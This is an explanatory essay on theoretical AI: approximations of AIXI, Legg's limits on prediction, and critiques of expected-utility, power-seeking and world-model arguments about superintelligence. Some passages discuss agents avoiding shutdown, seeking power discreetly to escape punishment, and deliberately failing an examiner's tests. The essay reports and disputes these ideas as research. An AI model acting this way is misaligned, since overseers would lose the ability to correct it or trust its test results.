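In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, the program that learned noughts and crosses and Pacman. Its compression method, context tree weighting, predicts the next bit from the bits just before it. The method doesn't rely on a fixed number of earlier bits, because it averages over every number up to a maximum. The "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, the random sampling of possible futures that the program uses to plan.

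Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, reran the program on three of its original tasks. One was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise chooses at random. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. Scissors averages 0 against random moves, but a third of the time it loses to rock, which makes the next round a certain win. These certain wins make up a quarter of all rounds, so the average reward is 0.25 per round.

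The other tasks were finding a goal on a grid of 16 squares and playing Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards in which players can bluff. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with enough computing time. In their shorter runs, with 40 to 200 sampled futures per decision, it did worse than a newer agent.

MC-AIXI-CTW also shows what AIXI loses when researchers simplify it this much. On the grid, its predictor looked back at most 96 bits, so it couldn't detect a pattern that depended on anything earlier. A short program can print the binary digits of π, so M loses only a limited number of bits before it predicts them almost perfectly. But as far as anyone can tell, a predictor that looks only at recent digits can't do better than guess, so it would lose about 1 bit per digit forever.

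A mixture over fewer worlds still has the dominance property against the predictors it contains. It has lost the guarantee against all the others.

### Doing the opposite

A better design could predict the digits of π, but no design can restore the whole guarantee. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows why by construction. For any program p that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run p, output the opposite of p's prediction, and add that bit to the sequence. Repeating this process produces a sequence on which p is wrong every time.

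If p gives probabilities instead, the second program prints whichever bit p assigns the lower probability. That bit's probability under p is at most 1/2, so p loses at least 1 bit per symbol. A rival predictor that contains the second program predicts the sequence perfectly, so its lead over p grows without limit.

Under the ceiling on prediction, a rival's total lead over M is at most the length of the rival's program. The theorem fails if any computable predictor replaces M, even a transformer trained to imitate M, because a program can compute that predictor's predictions and output the opposite. No program can reliably do this to M, because M's predictions are not computable.

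Legg used the same construction to show that powerful predictors must be complex. He says a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. For any predictor p, a program that outputs the opposite of each of p's predictions is only a few lines longer than p, so a short predictor always fails on some sequence with a short description. A predictor that learns every sequence with a description of up to n bits must therefore be at least n bits long, give or take a constant.

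Predictors of roughly this length exist. Each contains the number of programs up to n bits long that keep printing forever, so it can run all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed enough symbols, then ignore the rest. But finding this number in general would require solving the halting problem, and a predictor can't learn it from the sequence.

Mathematicians can't get around this by proving that some particular predictor works. A program could search through all proofs until it finds one showing that a certain predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits, and then print that predictor. The program needs only a fixed number of bits, plus about log₂ n bits to specify n. For large enough n, a successful search would therefore give a short description of a predictor that has no short description. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that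 this limit is reached at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and logical system. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### Whether a superintelligence must be complex

Unless a real superintelligence has to learn sequences that take an enormous amount of computation to produce, the theorem doesn't support the conclusion that it must be more complex than AIXI.

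Legg also proved that one short predictor eventually learns every sequence that some program can generate within a certain time limit. From some point on, the program must reach the nth symbol within 2^n steps. For the 300th symbol, the limit is about 2 × 10^90 steps, so it excludes hardly anything a computer could produce in practice. Legg says the limit could be even more generous.

The short predictor is too slow to be practical. After 100 symbols, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. A superintelligence has to be much faster, and its developers may have to make it more complex. Long programs are often faster than short ones because they store answers that a short program would have to compute. But this is an engineering argument, and the theorem doesn't establish how complex a fast predictor must be.

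The construction still works when time is limited. Any predictor fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to produce than its predictions. For example, a footballer who could run an exact copy of a robot goalkeeper before each penalty could always shoot the other way. The robot could save about half the shots by diving at random, but more intelligence wouldn't help unless it made the copy too slow for the footballer to use. A much less capable opponent could therefore beat a first superintelligence at some games, given a copy of it and enough computing power.

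### Two approximations that never agree

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that the same construction undermines the usual defence of Solomonoff's theory. When critics object that the theory's predictions depend on the choice of reference machine, defenders reply that the differences disappear as evidence accumulates. Defenders also say that computers can approximate the predictions, in response to the objection that nobody can compute them. Neth argues that this second reply undermines the first, because two approximations may never agree.

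He relies on an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. If a computer can calculate a set of probabilities, some computable sequence always continues with the bit the computer considers less likely. Each new bit at least halves the probability of the sequence so far, so the computer gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations can therefore exclude different sequences. If only the first approximation excludes the true sequence, no amount of evidence will make it agree with the second.

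A toy example shows how this happens. Two predictors each give half their weight to a fair coin. The first gives its other half to an endless string of 0s, and the second to an endless string of 1s. Both then receive only 0s. After ten 0s, the first predictor gives the next 0 a probability of 99.95%. The second has only the coin left, so it gives every later 0 a probability of 50%.

Requiring all approximations to exclude the same sequences would make them share an assumption about the world beyond its being computable, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Neth also considers the reply that the uncomputable probabilities are a person's real beliefs and the approximations are only tools for reporting them, but he doubts that a physical agent could have beliefs it can't compute.

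The dilemma is a strong objection to the claim that Solomonoff's theory gives every reasoner an objective starting point, but it is less serious for what a real machine can do. Two approximations that both give some weight to the true source of the data will converge to it, and therefore to each other. If both include every process that a program can simulate within some generous time limit, they will disagree forever only about worlds outside that limit. But such worlds may be ordinary ones. Hutter gives the chemistry of biological molecules, which a superintelligence would have to predict to design drugs, as an example of an environment that is hard to calculate.

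### Replacing planning with self-prediction

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent meant to match AIXI's performance by predicting its own future actions instead of searching through possible plans. It keeps a mixture of possible worlds, as AIXI does, and a second mixture of possible policies, which it uses to predict its actions. In each cycle, it works out how much reward would follow each available action if it then behaved as predicted, takes the best one, and uses that choice to improve its predictions of itself.

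This is closer to how some successful AI systems work. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, trains a network to predict the moves its search finds, so it doesn't have to search from scratch for every new position.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's as it gains experience. But the proof assumes that Self-AIXI isn't much worse at predicting what it would do after actions it rarely takes than after those it usually takes.

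Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms. Room A has two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. Room B gives 0.6 whatever the agent does. AIXI plans to press the good button, so it goes to room A. Self-AIXI might initially assign equal probability to pressing each button. It then values room A at only 0.5, so it goes to room B. It would press the good button if it ever entered room A, but it never finds this out and keeps collecting 0.6.

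Self-AIXI might avoid this mistake by generalising from other situations in which it chose the better of two buttons. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their assumption holds except in some exotic cases. They needed a further assumption to prove that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally whenever some agent could do so across all the worlds Self-AIXI considers. They haven't found an interesting set of worlds and policies that satisfies this further assumption.

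Kim and Lee replaced the assumption about untried actions with random exploration. If Self-AIXI sometimes acts at random, it will occasionally enter room A, press the good button, and learn that it presses that button there. They proved that this version eventually gets within a chosen margin ε of the best reward still available. It can't do better because it never stops exploring.

### An agent without a model of the world

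Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action instead of modeling the world. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally acts at random. Since it can't check a prediction until the rewards arrive, it rotates among several predictors, each of which waits for the rewards it needs before predicting again.

The proof gives settings that are sufficient for a chosen level of performance. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, the agent can end up within 0.1 of the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by predicting the rewards over 917 cycles, rounding the total to one of 10,000 levels, rotating 1,307 predictors, and acting at random once every 10,000 cycles.

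AIQI's guarantee is in one way stronger than AIXI's. AIQI eventually comes within the margin in every world that satisfies the theorem's conditions. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this when the margin is below 1/4. AIQI also comes within the margin by AIXI's standard, which is expected reward averaged over possible worlds.

But the extra guarantee comes from exploration, which can be fatal. If one of two available actions always destroys the agent, an agent that acts at random once every 10,000 cycles on average has about a 63% chance of taking that action within 20,000 cycles. The destroyed agent would still count as optimal, like BayesExp behind the wrong door. Catt and colleagues point out that agents with the strongest guarantees of this kind are certain to die eventually.

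The proof for AIQI also requires its predictors' hypotheses to include one that correctly describes the rewards AIQI will get. Those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictors, so the hypothesis has to describe a world that contains AIQI itself. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that lets AIXI-like agents reason about one another, so no computer can run that version of AIQI.

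A simplified version that does run, using context tree weighting, did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three games for the same amount of computing time. This is evidence that the method uses computing time efficiently, but not that the theorem applies to the program, which uses fewer predictors than the proof requires and doesn't consider every computable hypothesis. The program also played up to 100,000 cycles, compared with MC-AIXI-CTW's 10,000, so the experiment doesn't show that it learns more from the same amount of experience, which is supposed to be AIXI's great strength.

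### Learning from a clumsy teacher

AIQI and AIXI can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Kim and Lee prove this using a task with short episodes. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it presses button 1 throughout an episode. If it starts with button 1 but later presses another, it gets nothing. If it starts with another button, it gets a small reward, say 0.2, whatever it does next.

Both agents now learn by watching a clumsy teacher, who completes the sequence only 10% of the time after starting with button 1. Starting with that button earns the teacher 0.1 on average, so AIQI learns to start with another button, which earns 0.2. AIXI learns the rules from the same record and predicts that it would do better than the teacher, so it presses button 1 throughout and gets the full reward.

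AIQI could correct its mistake later by acting for itself, and it provably will eventually if the theorem's conditions hold. Until then, two agents with nearly the same long-run guarantee behave quite differently. So even if we proved that a real machine approaches AIXI's reward, we couldn't predict from that alone what the machine will do when people first give it control.

### Which properties survive

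| Agent | Can a computer run it? | What survives | What the guarantee omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | In principle | Its estimate of its own value is at least as high as that of any program within its limits that has a short enough proof | Programs without such proofs, and the reward AIXItl actually gets |
| Near-optimal AIXI | Only in the limit | Expected reward within ε of AIXI's | Any sign of when the answer is good enough |
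| MC-AIXI-CTW | Yes | The best average reward across the worlds its predictor can represent, if it searches long enough | All other computable worlds |
| Self-AIXI | No | Expected reward that approaches AIXI's | Cases where it badly mispredicts what it would do after untried actions |
| Self-AIXI with exploration | No | Reward that eventually comes within ε of the best still available | Harm from irreversible mistakes |
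| AIQI | No | The same, provided its predictors include the truth about its own rewards | Harm from irreversible mistakes, and optimal behaviour after watching someone else |

Only MC-AIXI-CTW is practical, and it keeps AIXI's optimality only by considering far fewer worlds. The guarantees for Self-AIXI and AIQI cover more worlds but don't limit how long the agents take to perform well. An agent could therefore meet every condition of these guarantees and still perform badly for longer than the first superintelligence exists. In 2003 Hutter called proofs of how much reward AIXI collects within a finite time the major theoretical challenge, and the newer theorems don't meet it.

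## Whether the conclusions hold for capable agents of any design

Some conclusions about AIXI depend on its mathematics. For example, the limit on prediction holds because the universal mixture M contains every computable predictor. Other conclusions might require only that an agent performs well, whatever its design. These would be more useful for forecasting, because a first superintelligence will perform well by definition, but nobody knows how it will work.

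### Machines that nobody can exploit

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice. An agent rates every outcome with a utility and gives every possible state of the world a probability. It then picks the action a with the highest average utility:

EU(a) = Σ(s) P(s) · U(a, s)

AIXI is an expected utility maximiser that uses the universal prior for its probabilities and total reward for its utility. If every sophisticated machine had to maximise expected utility, they would all share the general form of AIXI's equation, even if their developers had never heard of AIXI.

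In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines an argument for this conclusion. Suppose a trader prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap that for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It is now three pence poorer with nothing to show for it, and its preferences will lead it to make the same trades again. Philosophers call this kind of cycle a money pump.

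The trader violates transitivity, one of four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it gets the rest of the time.
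- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximises expected utility. The argument also needs two premises: that any agent that violates a condition is open to a money pump, and that sophisticated AI won't be, because developers and competition will remove such weaknesses. Bales rejects both premises. He also says the conclusion is useful only if it helps to predict what the AI will do, and he denies that it does.

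Nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might refuse to accept even a tiny risk of some disaster. It would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, just as it would to avoid a 10% risk. This is odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its money, so it has no guaranteed loss.

Bales also doubts that sophisticated systems will avoid every money pump. Company boards decide by majority vote, so they can have circular preferences, yet many survive in highly competitive markets. A weakness does no harm until someone discovers it and has the motive and means to exploit it. Fraudsters usually rely on lies or better information, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against either. The effort needed to remove every inconsistency might be better used to teach the system about the stock market. Exact consistency can also require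 an impossible amount of computation if the system describes the world in fine detail.

His objection to the argument's usefulness matters most for forecasting. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, since we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Even the fruit trader might want a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. AIXI's equation avoids this problem because Hutter specified both the probabilities and the utility. The general argument leaves both open, so it can't rule out any behaviour.

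Bales thinks weaker arguments still hold. Training and competition may make machines more consistent, especially in situations they often face or that people could exploit. Researchers could drop continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption. To predict anything, they would also have to defend some claim about the machines' preferences, such as that their utility functions will be simple. Bales recommends using expected utility alongside other models, including game theory.

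### Counting the goals that favour power

Other researchers have tried to avoid assuming what goal a machine has by counting over all the goals it could have. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that training an agent with reward need not make it seek reward.

The agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, each with a reward, and already knows how its actions lead from one state to another. In the smallest example, the agent can enter a room on the right, which has two places where it can stay, or shut down and remain in that state forever. The example also has a room on the left, which we can ignore here.

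Suppose the three final states are worth 3, 1 and 0 in some order, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown is worth 3 in two of them, so shutting down is optimal for a third of the assignments. In the other four, one of the places in the room is worth 3, so going right is optimal. If the agent had 999 places to stay instead of two, shutdown would be optimal for only one assignment in 1,000.

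The general theorem compares two actions, A and B. Suppose the futures open to the agent after A include a copy of all those open to it after B, with some pairs of states swapped, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking A or B. Then, whatever the rewards are, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the states make A optimal as make B optimal. The proof swaps the rewards of the matching states to pair each arrangement that makes B optimal with one that makes A optimal.

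Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward a perfect agent could get from then on, across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. But seeking more power isn't always optimal. In another example, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, while one that leads to 2/3 is optimal for the rest.

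These theorems don't use AIXI's prior, but they do require a perfect agent. Turner and colleagues show why this matters with a choice between going left, towards two final states, and going right, towards three. Two of the states on the right can each be reached by only one of the agent's 10^(10^10) actions. With the same random rewards, a perfect agent has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. A real agent would almost certainly never find those two actions, so its power is 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right, and it gains power by going left instead.

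The count also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They still expect the main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies.

Training could produce power-seeking whether or not the theorem applies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that power often helps an agent do things that people reward, so training may reinforce seeking it. If developers punish the cases they notice, they may teach the agent to seek power more discreetly. These claims are about particular training methods, so experiments would have to settle them.

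### Sheep and old ladies

An agent can find power useful without pursuing it by every available means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors. A forecast of catastrophe therefore needs evidence that machines would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

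Thorstad also describes a simple change that reverses the result about shutdown. Designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the room on the right still has two places to stay and Dreamland has 998, Dreamland is best for 99.8% of reward assignments. Anyone who trusts the count must therefore accept that this implausibly easy change would make most agents harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would care little which sheep it was counting, and so would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, then the number of states no longer matters and can't be the reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

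This objection is hard to answer because the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, much as AIXI's score depends on the reference machine.

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, and the number of terrible options doesn't make him likely to want any of them. He expects a superintelligence trained on reasonable data to have values similarly far from random. This is plausible, but the agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin shows that values can be far from random and still be wrong.

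In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. Gallow finds that some choices are still more likely, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might not keep an agent's options open, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that agents would preserve their desires. It argues that an agent doesn't act irrationally just by abandoning a goal, because it no longer has the goal that the change would frustrate.

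In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence. He considers an expected-utility maximiser with random goals and compares positions by the range of probabilities the agent could give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability one. Extra money or computing power might widen the range this way by raising the chance of success whatever the goal.

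Such an agent will even take risks to gain power. Suppose it cares about only one outcome, which it can achieve with a probability of 50%, or 60% if it first acquires more computing power. If trying to acquire it carries a risk p of losing everything, the agent's chance of achieving the outcome is 0.6 × (1 − p) if it tries. This is more than 50% when p is below one in six, so the agent should then try.

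Real choices seldom have such a simple structure, because each option usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that many options can't be ranked by power without some knowledge of the agent's goals. He thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which could include a superintelligence. But his result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he is sceptical that optimisation will produce expected utility maximisers by removing money pumps.

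### A model of the world

A more promising approach starts from what an agent can do and assumes nothing about what it wants. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see everything and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by following a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

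Now let P be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to another particular state. Someone who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate, P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5, the goals have up to 101 sub-goals, and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent. The error is then at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

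The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and watching which one it pursues. Suppose a lever sometimes releases a ball. Before pulling it 100 times, the agent must commit to getting either at most 30 balls or more than 30. A competent agent will usually choose the likelier goal. The observer repeats the choice with 31 balls, then 32, and so on until the agent switches. If it switches at about 50, the lever probably releases a ball about half the time. An agent that lacked this information couldn't choose well throughout the series.

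The robot doesn't need a part that simulates the world, because the information can be spread throughout the rules that determine its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean the probabilities of what will happen after each action.

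Their theorem also avoids the problem Bales found with expected utility, which is that we can invent beliefs and desires to fit an agent that acts at random. Those beliefs needn't be true, whereas the estimate in the theorem has to match the real environment.

The result doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. The theorem also allows an agent to meet the standard while being badly wrong about the probability of a rare event, such as an unlikely disaster. If P is 0.001 and the other numbers stay the same, the error can be as large as 0.0063, more than six times P.

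Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from agents that did well on average, and the model's error shrank at the expected rate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe their whole environment and to agents with a narrower range of abilities.

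### How far an agent can fall short

A first superintelligence will make mistakes, so it matters how much error each conclusion allows. The exact claim about expected utility allows none, because a single circular preference makes it false. Bales's weaker version allows for inconsistency, but nobody has established how inconsistent a given machine will be.

The power-seeking theorems don't cover agents that settle for a good result instead of the best one. In the example with shutdown and two places to stay, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent accepts anything within 0.2 of the best. Shutdown is optimal for a third of reward functions but acceptable for about 53% of them. The theorems don't determine which acceptable option the agent will take.

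The world-model theorem tolerates much more. When P is 0.5, an agent can succeed far less often than the best possible agent and still guarantee an error of at most 0.1, as long as it does so on long enough goals:

| Success rate compared with the best possible agent | Sub-goals needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 |
| 50% | 101 |
| 10% | 501 |
| 1% | 5,001 |

The requirement in the last row is stricter than it looks. If every sub-goal adds the same chance of an avoidable failure, an agent can reach 1% of the best success rate over 5,001 sub-goals only if that chance is below about one in 1,100. An agent with a 1% chance of avoidable failure at each sub-goal does so badly on long goals that the theorem can never guarantee an error below about 0.12 in its model, though the model may be more accurate than that.

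Richens and colleagues infer a limit on capable machines of any design. If part of the world is too complex to learn, or data about it are too scarce, no agent can be sure of handling long tasks there. It would have to learn as it went, and experiments take time. This limit doesn't depend on AIXI, but it isn't quantified. It doesn't determine how quickly a superintelligence could learn biology or politics, or how broad its abilities will be.

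The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also rules out permanent shutdown and traps, such as the two doors that lock behind it. Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown requires permanent shutdown to be possible, so we can't combine the two theorems to show that any competent agent will understand its world and avoid being switched off.

The theorem also doesn't determine what the agent will use its model for. It gives some support to one of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's assumptions, that an advanced agent can work out how its environment operates, but not to the idea that the agent will try to control its reward. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. But their method relies on the agent trying to achieve whatever goals the examiner sets, and a machine with its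 own goals might fail on purpose.

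## How far below the ceiling the first superintelligence would lie

We can learn little about the first superintelligence from a limit on every possible machine unless the superintelligence comes close to that limit. The speed of light, for example, is an upper limit on how fast anyone can swim, but it is far too high to help predict a swimmer's speed. For most of the known limits, the gap between the limit and the first superintelligence is either enormous or impossible to measure.

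### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence, in addition to AIXI's, and some of these come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to go halfway round the Earth's surface. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold, and Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase information.

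The speed of physical processes would also limit a superintelligence. Suppose human experts take ten years to develop a new drug, four spent thinking and six waiting for trial results. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, unless it could design quicker trials or simulate the patients. Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to need perhaps a tenth of the time that experts do, which here would be one year, and it couldn't achieve that just by thinking faster.

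Two other limits concern what a machine can build and observe. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but can't be made in a finite space with finite energy, and instruments have finite precision. The last two limits come from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, and from logic, which shows that some problems have no general solution.

Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could accomplish a particular task, such as restoring the pre-industrial climate. For example, no machine can solve the halting problem for every program, but one might still solve it for every program that anyone cares about. Similarly, a machine can play chess extremely well without playing perfectly.

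A more useful theorem would show that even a good approximation is out of reach. Computer scientists have proved some theorems of this kind. In a puzzle called MAX-3SAT, a player sets switches to true or false to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a long list, where each condition can be satisfied in any of three ways. Setting the switches by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that unless P = NP, which most experts doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better result, even on puzzles where all the conditions can be satisfied at once. But his theorem concerns the hardest puzzles, and the ones people need to solve may be much easier. Genewein and colleagues say that much less is known about approximate answers than exact ones. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding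 one and running it.

### A data centre at Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle is easier to compare with a real machine. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts. The most bits it could erase in a second is therefore

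946,000,000 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 3 × 10^29

Recent AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 low-precision arithmetic operations per joule, including the energy used for cooling. At that rate, the data centre would perform about 10^21 operations a second, and Landauer's limit would allow around 300 million bit erasures with the energy used for each operation. An ordinary circuit might erase about a thousand bits to multiply two short numbers. On these assumptions, the same electricity could power about 300,000 times as much arithmetic at Landauer's limit.

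Even this isn't a firm ceiling on computation, because the principle applies only to erasing information. In theory, a computer that kept all its intermediate results and then undid its steps could use less energy.

Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent an intelligence explosion from becoming infinite. But he points out that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the Earth into the best possible computer would still transform the world. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second. By that measure, the data centre matches 100,000 to a million brains. If operations alone determined ability, it could already outperform the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

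### What brute force buys

Extra computation is especially unhelpful to AIXItl, the version of AIXI that runs every program up to a certain length. Each additional bit of length doubles its work, so 300,000 times as much computation would let it consider programs only 18 bits longer, which is about two characters of text.

Exhaustive search in chess has the same problem. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so searching one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much computation. With 300,000 times as much computation, the search would reach only three or four moves further, counting both players' moves.

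Genewein and colleagues argue that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5. Together these multiply the available computation by about 3.75 each year, which would lengthen AIXItl's programs by about 1.9 bits a year, or 19 bits in a decade.

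Practical systems improve much faster because they use assumptions about which possibilities are worth considering, some built in by engineers and others learned from data. But Genewein and colleagues warn that these assumptions can limit a system. If it can't represent the right answer, more computation won't help it find one. The first superintelligence will probably depend heavily on such assumptions, so its distance from the ceiling will depend on what they exclude and can't be calculated from how much computation it uses.

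### The falling apple

A machine with plenty of computation also needs data to learn from. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an ideal reasoner could learn far more from a little data than people expect. He imagines a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 that receives a series of pictures encoded in flickering stars, at one bit a second. The first picture contains about 4 million bits, and people study it for ten years before the next one arrives. By the fifth, they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe and can predict almost exactly what they will see.

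Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that data limits what anyone can infer. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so it takes at least 20 bits to single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses. But he objects to the assumption that this limit must be close to what humans can do. A supernova's power is limited too, but it still isn't safe to stand near one. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data with perfect efficiency.

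In 2023, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputed the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* but accepted that the first few frames could be very informative. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, a superintelligence might infer that it was a solid object in three-dimensional space, and a third frame could reveal that it was accelerating. Each later frame adds less, and the 21st frame of a steady fall contains almost no information that the first 20 didn't.

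The frames also don't show why the apple falls. Newton's law implies that two apples attract each other, but on camera they fall side by side without visibly moving together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a figure about ten times smaller because of a calculation error.) A gentle breeze pushes on the apple billions of times harder. More videos might not help, because air flowing around the apples could also draw them slightly closer together.

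A superintelligence watching video of a falling apple could find simpler explanations than Newton's, such as that everything accelerates downwards or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that a superintelligence could do physics far faster than people did, but not without suitable experiments.

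### What a proper estimate would need

The disagreement is partly about what it means to consider a theory. An agent that uses the universal prior gives some weight to every computable theory before it sees any data, so in that sense it is considering general relativity from the start. titotal interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that the theory would seem fairly likely. To settle whether it would, we would need to estimate how complex the theory is, how much the data favour it, and how much computation it takes to find it.

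The first two determine the odds between a theory A and a rival B:

odds of A to B = 2^−(K(A) − K(B)) · P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The program whose length K measures has to include whatever connects the theory to the picture, such as the camera's position and the unseen planet's mass. That part may be longer than the law of physics itself.

Suppose general relativity takes 900 more bits to state than a rule that things accelerate downwards. If both theories predict the frames equally well, the odds of general relativity against the simpler rule remain 2^−900 however many frames arrive. Three uncompressed frames of a million pixels each contain about 72 million bits. Yudkowsky is right that this could easily be enough to identify a 1,000-bit theory, but nearly all of those bits describe things like the colour of the apple. Over a one-metre fall, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by at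 most a few billionths of a metre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre.

A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the superintelligence has to explain the whole picture, including the light and the shape of the apple. A single deep theory might do this in fewer bits than a collection of simple rules, and general relativity might be part of it. This is possible in principle, but nobody has measured the lengths of the competing programs. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's post were also computer-generated, by programs that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a superintelligence that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong.

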